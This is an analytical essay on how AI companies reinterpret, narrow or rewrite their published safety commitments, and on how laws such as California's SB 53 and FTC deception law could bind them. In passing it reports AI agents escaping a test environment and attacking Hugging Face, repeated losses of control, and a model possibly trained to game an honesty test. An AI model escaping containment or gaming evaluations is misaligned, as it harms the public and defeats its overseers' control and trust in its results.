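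Once an interpretation survives its first dispute, a developer can also reuse it more easily. *Rhetorical adaptation, normative resistance and international order-making*, a study of how China responded to the principle that states should protect people from mass atrocities, argues that rhetorical adaptation can change a norm's content without making the state look obstructive. Something similar could happen to a safety framework. If OpenAI's reading of the cyber rule goes unchallenged for long enough, people may come to believe the rule always meant that.

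None of this shows that the companies acted in bad faith. People who write a policy often don't foresee the case that later tests it, and a developer may sincerely read its own rule more narrowly than outsiders do. The four releases also lack the clearest sign of evasion that Búzás describes, since each company had an ordinary commercial reason for its release. The timing of the explanations is more suspicious. OpenAI could have amended its framework earlier, but it published its clarification of the cyber rule in the system card for the model that needed it, so readers couldn't know whether it had always held that view.

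### When they fail

Numerical limits are the hardest commitments for a developer to explain away. People can dispute whether an increase in performance is "material", but not whether 71.9 is more than 50, so xAI had to claim an exemption. Anyone could compare that claim with the rule without technical knowledge. xAI's defence probably persuaded fewer people than OpenAI's, although no survey has measured this.

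The model stayed on the market anyway. Putting a number in a commitment makes a breach easier to recognise, but it doesn't make anyone care about the breach. xAI had less of a safety reputation to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic, and it had good reason to think that people who wanted a fast, cheap coding model would not leave over an honesty test score.

Plain words can work almost as well as a number if they can be read only one way, as with the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. When the text is harder to follow, experts can help by explaining it, because most people decide whom to believe without studying the documents. The lawyers who attacked the torture memo in 2004 did this for the public. They could show that it used a definition taken from laws on health benefits, a flaw that was easy to explain and hard to defend. They also came from both parties, so the government could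 not dismiss them all as political opponents.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, Calvin and the Midas Project published their readings within about a week of the release. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Their agreement probably stopped OpenAI's version from becoming the accepted one, but it did not persuade the company to withdraw its defence. All four were already known for criticising AI developers, so OpenAI could discount their reading more easily than one from a large customer or research partner.

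Critics need to challenge a reinterpretation quickly because developers release new models so often. Google had to defend its explanation of Deep Think for only seven days before it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and by then critics had little left to demand. The torture memo went almost two years without public scrutiny, and the office approved the CIA's methods during that time.

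If an expert interprets a commitment before anyone has broken it, the company cannot say that the interpretation was invented to attack a particular product. The April 2025 review of OpenAI's framework came close to this, but it recorded the reviewer's uncertainty, and OpenAI did not have to answer it. If someone had pressed OpenAI then to say whether a High cyber rating was enough on its own, the company would have had to choose an interpretation before it knew which one would be convenient.

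xAI's limit may have had some effect later. The company's subsequent model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% according to Gallagher, one percentage point inside the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest to meet its own rule, or trained it to do well on the test without making it more honest elsewhere. The margin is so small that xAI may also have been lucky.

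## What happens when a developer rewrites the commitment?

xAI had to explain why a limit of 50% did not apply to a model that scored 71.9%. If it had openly raised the limit first, it might have faced criticism for the change, but the release would not have broken any promise.

The invented figures from the deterrence condition show why a developer might rewrite a commitment rather than break it. Breaking a clear promise gained the developer $100 million and cost it an expected $288 million, an expected loss of $188 million per breach. Suppose announcing a rewrite costs $350 million in lost goodwill, but only once. The developer then gains $100 million on each later release at no further cost, and is ahead by the fourth. Detection and proof don't matter, because the developer announces the change itself.

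A developer that rewrites a commitment may face criticism only once, and that criticism may also be milder than the criticism for breaking it. When a developer withdraws a promise about dangerous models, it may not have built such a model yet, so critics have no reckless release to point to.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest revision history of any safety framework. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required tighter security and tighter controls on use. If Anthropic became able to build stronger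 models before it had the required safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, described the pause commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy. A footnote to the 2023 policy also ruled out lowering a model's level because other companies had built equally dangerous models, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

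Anthropic's commitment included an exception from the start, and the second version broadened it, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, of October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, while the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

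The October 2024 version also extended the time limit for tests from three months to six. In its running log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and says it extended the limit because the shorter one led to rushed and less reliable tests.

### The changes of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which specifies whom the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees secretly working for a capable government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". The second group included employees with access to the systems that process the weights, who are among the people best placed to steal them.

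Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under the ASL-3 standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, it applied the standard as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed it.

Anthropic recorded the change publicly but called it a "minor revision" and gave no reason for it in the log entry. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the next rewrite of the policy, offers a partial explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. On his account, the amendment settled a real ambiguity, but it did so in the company's favour, about a week before a launch that the stricter reading might have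 delayed.

A second promise lapsed at about the same time. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the May 2025 policy did not define ASL-4, even though Anthropic was now treating a model as ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

Anthropic had a partial defence, because its 2025 policy described the capabilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards. The policy did not describe the safeguards themselves, and Anthropic said in it that more information would follow in a future update. This fell short of what Anthropic had promised when it launched the policy in 2023, when it wrote of its ASL-4 measures that "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". The spokesperson did not need to argue about any of this, because a later version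 of the policy had replaced the promise.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table compares the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with that of earlier versions:

| Subject | Earlier wording | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (2023) | If Anthropic is in the lead, delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
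| The strictest safeguards | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without them (2025) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Rivals' models | Their risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one (2023) | "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" |
| Security against theft by states | "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard" once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress (2025) | A recommendation for the whole industry |
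| First threshold for automated AI research | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" (2025) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the new research threshold, in two narrow cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the more likely situation, where several companies are at a similar stage and at least one is careless.

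Williams and Freund describe the rewrite as a change of default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

The timing of the new research threshold invites suspicion, but the change had only a modest practical effect. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic already had the security that the old threshold required. The other requirement was a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, and on 10 February it had voluntarily published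 a report on much the same subject.

Anthropic replaced the old promises with several new ones. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must describe how it compares with those companies and what it has done to promote regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must then approve the report. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a review of whether it followed its own procedures.

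Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of them, including the launch of ambitious research projects on security. By July it had begun revising others. It had come to doubt that isolated computer networks were feasible within one or two years, and it had reworded a goal with a 90-day deadline for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave (Anthropic, 2026). The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Not every revision loosened the policy, since version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

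### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A lengthy laboratory trial had given ambiguous results. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

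Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was blunter about competition. In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, he said he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky makes a more unusual argument, that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would force it to pause or slow down, which would hurt the company badly and, in his view, bring little public benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

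Karnofsky has an interest in defending a rewrite that he led, but this admission is more credible because it reflects badly on his employer. It also identifies a drawback of pause commitments that outsiders would struggle to see. A developer judges its own models, so a harsher consequence for a bad result gives it a stronger reason not to find one. In the deterrence condition, a strict promise raises G, the gain from avoiding it, and the easiest way to avoid it is to produce a favourable test report that nobody outside can check.

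He also thinks that the policy worked best when its goals were hard but achievable. The ASL-3 rules pushed many departments to work together to block attempts to get weapons advice from Claude, and he believes they would not have done so otherwise. The ASL-4 goals seemed so remote that staff had no sensible plan for reaching them. He compares this with running a 5K, where trying for a personal record makes him faster than trying for a world record.

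Some of these reasons depend more on experience than others. Anthropic could hardly have known in 2023 that its test results would be so ambiguous. But it knew that it had competitors, and in a footnote it had considered and rejected the argument it later adopted. RAND published its report in 2024, yet in May 2025 Anthropic still described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By then Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite for about three months. He also writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. The company may have needed that year to reach agreement, but in the meantime the public was reading a promise that Karnofsky, who was responsible for revising it, already thought unwise.

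### The critics' case

Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. A Risk Report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release is unlikely to have the same effect.

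They also feared that other companies would drop their own promises without adopting the new reporting that Anthropic had added. They asked why Anthropic had not promised more of what it could do alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They argued that if no company can slow down unless the others do, then by its own logic Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

Many people also felt misled. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and did not correct that impression. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this. He had always regarded the policy as a first draft, and says he would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had known how people would treat later changes.

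Even so, Williams and Freund became more favourable to the new policy after studying it. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They doubted it would have paused, and thought relying on the exception would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They therefore preferred that it openly drop the promise.

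That conclusion depends on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused, which nobody can now test. Later events complicate it slightly. In August 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face and similar incidents of its own, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, though it had not promised to. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The old promise would have mattered if Anthropic had wanted to continue and critics had needed a text to show that it should not.

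### What did the rewrite cost Anthropic?

There is little sign that rewriting its commitment hurt Anthropic much. The company later raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors might have paid even more if it had kept its promise, but it seems at least as likely that they welcomed the removal of a rule that could have stopped it from releasing products.

There is also no public evidence that customers left over the change. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was a serious protest by a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, but it came more than six months after the change, and he directed it at OpenAI as well. The change also had few legal consequences, because Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with laws such as California's.

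Even the AI Safety Index, whose publisher wants Anthropic to restore the pause commitment, gave the company the same overall grade as in the previous edition.

Another dispute makes these observations harder to interpret. Anthropic published version 3.0 a week before the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Customers and staff who might have been angry about the change to the pause commitment had a reason to support the company, and journalists had a bigger story to cover. Without the dispute, the rewrite could have hurt Anthropic more.

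Anthropic's clearest loss was trust among people who follow AI safety closely, though some of them had little trust left. One reader commented under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic's weakening of its commitments "was expected to happen". People who already expected a developer to break a promise cannot punish it very heavily for doing so. Anthropic may lose more later if its next promise brings it less goodwill than the first one did.

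### Did four companies move the goalposts?

Other developers have also made their promises depend on competitors. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

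These conditions are useful, especially the public acknowledgement, which would let critics challenge a particular decision. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The last condition also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If that competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly reduce its own and still be more protective. Other developers with similar clauses could then treat OpenAI's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower theirs.

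In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios reported the criticism in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

The companies' own texts support the charge most strongly against Anthropic, which removed a general promise to pause and kept two narrow ones. OpenAI weakened its promise by adding the rival clause but did not void it, because the 2025 framework still forbids further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until the safeguards are ready.

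Google DeepMind weakened its commitment in a way that is easy to miss. In its first framework, published in May 2024, the company said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it said only that its response might include a hold. It added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

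The charge against Meta is the hardest to confirm. Its framework of February 2025 defined danger by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could always have lowered the rating of Meta's. Because this weakness was in the original promise, it does not show a retreat. Meta has since published a fuller framework, but the institute does not identify in its summary which words became weaker. In its recommendations, the institute also asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes to pause commitments.

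"Moving the goalposts" is therefore a fair description of what three companies did, although it suggests more coordination and a more complete withdrawal than the texts show. The texts share a condition about competitors, which now appears in the companies' public statements too. The institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

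### Google's weapons pledge

Google's pledge on weapons is a useful comparison because public pressure helped to create it. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When employees learned of the contract, several thousand signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Days later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas.

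The pledge lasted more than six years, until Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and that democracies should lead. In place of the list, Google promised appropriate human oversight and work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A critic could have shown that a weapons contract broke the old pledge, but a breach of the new one is harder to show because Google decides what oversight is appropriate.

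Some employees objected, but not on the scale of 2018, and Google did not restore the list. Staff now knew that open dissent could get them fired, because Google had dismissed dozens of employees in April 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. An engineer who wanted to leave Google on principle also had fewer places to go, because OpenAI had already removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American national security agencies that November.

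Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply the day after Google changed its principles, but the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the change. Alphabet had reported its quarterly results on the same day as the change, with weaker cloud sales than analysts expected and plans to spend about $75 billion on infrastructure. Those results explain the fall much better.

Staff pressure won a promise from Google in 2018 but could not preserve it. The original protest targeted a specific contract, and employees could see whether Google gave it up. When Google deleted the list containing that promise in 2025, there was no new contract for employees to target.

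### Learning or escape?

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anybody had much experience testing for dangerous capabilities, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is dishonourable. Otherwise, he argues, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes. Outsiders often cannot judge the merits, because the company holds most of the evidence, but they can still look at how it made the change.

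Timing is the most informative sign. A developer that revises a rule long before it applies does not yet know how much the rule would constrain it, while one that revises it just before a release may be avoiding a burden it can already foresee. The developer's reasons also matter, particularly whether they include something it has learned since making the promise. Competition is a weak reason by this standard, because every developer knew from the start that it had rivals. A third sign is whether the developer replaced the old promise with something outsiders can check.

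| Change | Timing | Main reason given | Replacement | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic extends its testing interval (2024) | After missing the old limit by three days | Rushed tests were less reliable | A longer limit | Mostly learning |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard (2025) | Eight days before a release under that standard | None in the log entry | None | Closer to escape |
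| OpenAI adds its rival clause (2025) | Before any announced use | A careless rival would raise the risk anyway | Four conditions for using it | Mixed |
| Google drops its weapons pledge (2025) | After rivals had loosened similar limits | Competition and geopolitics | A general promise of oversight | Closer to escape |
| Anthropic drops its general pause commitment (2026) | Before the costliest thresholds, but just after trouble with a lower one | Ambiguous tests, weak regulation, competition | Risk Reports, a roadmap and narrower promises to delay | Mixed |

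These assessments are judgements. Readers who accept that one company's pause would only help careless rivals will see more learning in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, while those who think the promise mattered precisely because it required a sacrifice will see more escape. The case for escape is stronger for the 2025 security change, which was much smaller but had the worst timing and the least explanation.

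None of the five changes came with meaningful advance notice. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can comply without giving any warning. Publishing a proposed change some weeks before it took effect would give staff, customers and outside experts time to object. It would also show that the developer had some confidence that its reasons could withstand their objections.

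Critics' reactions affect how developers revise their commitments. If critics condemn every rewrite equally, a developer gains nothing by explaining itself or replacing what it removes, and may prefer to keep an unworkable promise and find reasons why it never applies. But a promise lasts only until it becomes burdensome if critics accept any rewrite with a long enough explanation. Pressure is most useful when a late, unexplained change hurts a developer clearly more than an early one backed by evidence. Anthropic's experience in 2025 and 2026 gives little sign that audiences make that distinction yet.

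## Could law or better wording close the ways out?

If audiences don't punish a developer for breaking or quietly loosening a promise, a court might. Legislators can make this possible without writing detailed safety rules, by requiring a company to follow whatever rules it has published or by treating a false promise as a form of deception. Developers can also write promises that are harder to escape.

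### A law that makes developers follow their own rules

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically about frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law took effect at the start of 2026.

The main duties in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

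- publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, and comply with it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results no later than the day it releases a new frontier model;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework;
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

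The legislature let developers set their own thresholds and safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that this was a low floor, because a company can adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would have equalled about 26 minutes of revenue. In the earlier invented example, where a breach gained the developer $100 million, the fine would add less than $1 million to the expected penalty.

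SB 53 is more likely to work through the other terms in the deterrence condition. It raises p, the chance of detection, by requiring reports and by protecting employees responsible for safety risks who tell the attorney general about a violation. It raises q because a judge can decide what a framework means, and the company can then no longer present the breach as a disagreement with its critics. A ruling might also raise C by making customers and investors take the breach more seriously.

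The law closes some ways out better than others. Relabelling a model is harder because the law defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing power, including any used for later fine-tuning. A developer can't exempt a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, just because it already sells a stronger one. But each developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so a dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think could happen again.

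A developer can still escape a commitment by reinterpreting it unless the attorney general is willing to sue. The law excuses a company's misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own rules could still be liable for breaking them.

The law does the least to stop developers from rewriting their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't have to give notice beforehand, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version, and publish the change and its justification almost a month later.

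An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement that developers get independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted smaller developers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

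The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories must give regulators their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to affect a decision about a release.

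### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer protection law can also apply to voluntary commitments, even if it never mentions AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by U.S. businesses. Since the late 1990s it has used this power to enforce companies' own privacy policies. Many of those companies had no legal duty to promise privacy, but the FTC could accuse them of deceiving customers if they broke a promise they had made.

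The FTC's case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, is especially relevant because the company rewrote its promise. Gateway promised in its privacy policy not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children. It then changed the policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had given their details under the old one.

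The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived its customers by breaking the original promise, and that applying the new policy to old data was unfair in itself. Gateway settled in 2004. It agreed to get customers' consent before applying such a change to information it had already collected, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data.

Deception law also gives companies less protection for ambiguous statements than public debate does. Under the FTC's policy, if reasonable consumers could take a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. A developer accused in the press of breaking a vague promise can benefit from offering a second plausible reading. That reading wouldn't be enough to defend the developer against the FTC if reasonable consumers had understood the promise the way its critics did.

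Using this approach on safety frameworks faces two obstacles. First, the FTC has to show that the misleading statement was material, meaning it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did. Most people who pay for a chatbot have probably never read the developer's safety framework, although a business customer might choose a supplier because of it. Second, Gateway's customers had handed over their data in reliance on the promise, whereas someone who merely felt reassured by a pause commitment gave the developer nothing it could misuse after rewriting the commitment.

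The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. The large penalties come when a company violates the order that settled the first case. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order it had accepted in 2012 to settle a privacy case. A first case against an AI developer might therefore matter mainly because it would turn voluntary promises into an order that the FTC could enforce for years.

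In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expected it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Their testimony and documents could reveal what a developer knew when it made a promise, which critics can rarely find out. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says he will enforce existing law strictly, but he has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. By the end of October the investigation had not led to a public finding against any developer.

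### Separate documents for the law

SB 53 enforces the framework a company publishes to comply with it, which need not be the company's most demanding one. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that Anthropic is now legally bound by a vague document, and not by its detailed commitments.

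OpenAI did something similar on 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said the new document would focus on "specific regulatory obligations", while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that went beyond legal requirements.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Some of its statements are firm, such as that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It uses tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and it "may" ask outside experts for advice. The tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, are mostly "exploratory". The public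 version is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI uses for the EU code.

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. A developer that faces penalties for every departure from a document will want to promise only what it is sure it can do, and may prefer to try out more ambitious rules in a separate one. OpenAI also points out that its two frameworks use different definitions. The Preparedness Framework, for instance, doesn't depend on how much computing power a model used. If the law applied to every safety document a company wrote, the company might delete the ambitious ones.

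The separation still weakens SB 53, because the most useful promises now fall mainly outside the duty to comply. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, and could argue that the company had also broken the law. OpenAI could now reply to the same accusation that the law covers a different framework.

That reply wouldn't fully protect OpenAI, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. The attorney general could still bring a case if OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, but the case would be much harder if OpenAI admitted breaking it.

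### Astra's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow even the thinner document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The complaint covered the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, the full GPT-5.6 released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that none of their system cards assigned the framework's risk tiers. The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations of SB 53.

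OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

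The complaint is stronger for some of the four kinds of risk in OpenAI's legal document than for others. For cyberattacks, omitting the tier looks like a technicality. The document puts a model in Tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI said almost exactly this about Astra. A reader could work out the tier from the published rating. The biological and chemical tiers also closely match the levels in the Preparedness Framework. The document doesn't define separate tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have assigned one.

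Readers can't infer the missing result for loss of control from another rating, however, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, as the Midas Project points out. OpenAI's legal document does set out three tiers for it. A model is in Tier 2, for example, if it matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI had good reason to say where Astra stood, since its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

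OpenAI's best defence is the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". It could argue that a tier was not yet practicable for loss of control, especially as it had called those tiers exploratory. But in the same document, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and likelihood of harm from loss of control, and reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If it did that review, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result by the release. If it didn't, it needs to explain why the review was inappropriate for its most capable model. So the complaint is fairly strong on loss of control, though a judge might accept OpenAI's reading of the exception.

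No court has ruled on this, and the official actions since then have concerned other conduct. On 1 October California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, but did not mention the missing tiers.

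Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack followed on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. For example, CBS News reports that Bonta alleged OpenAI had assured the public that its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

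So when California sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing, it based both claims on older and broader laws than SB 53. The state is asking for court orders, repayment of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 times that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents, the two named defendants would together owe only about $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

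Other states have used consumer law against OpenAI. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued in June under the state's deceptive practices act, mainly over harm to children who used ChatGPT, and is trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable. By November at least eight states had sued over the chatbot's effects on users, according to the Associated Press. These cases may not show how courts would treat a company that broke its safety framework, because people who say a product injured them are clearer victims than people who might be harmed by an untested model.

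### Who should write the rules?

SB 53 would constrain developers more if legislators decided what a framework must contain. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has said that leaving that decision to companies is arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

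Anthropic's experience supports him, since its quick biology tests stopped being informative as its models improved. If California had written those tests into law in 2023, companies might still be spending money on them, and changing them would have required a vote. A bad threshold could also give the public false confidence in a model that passed.

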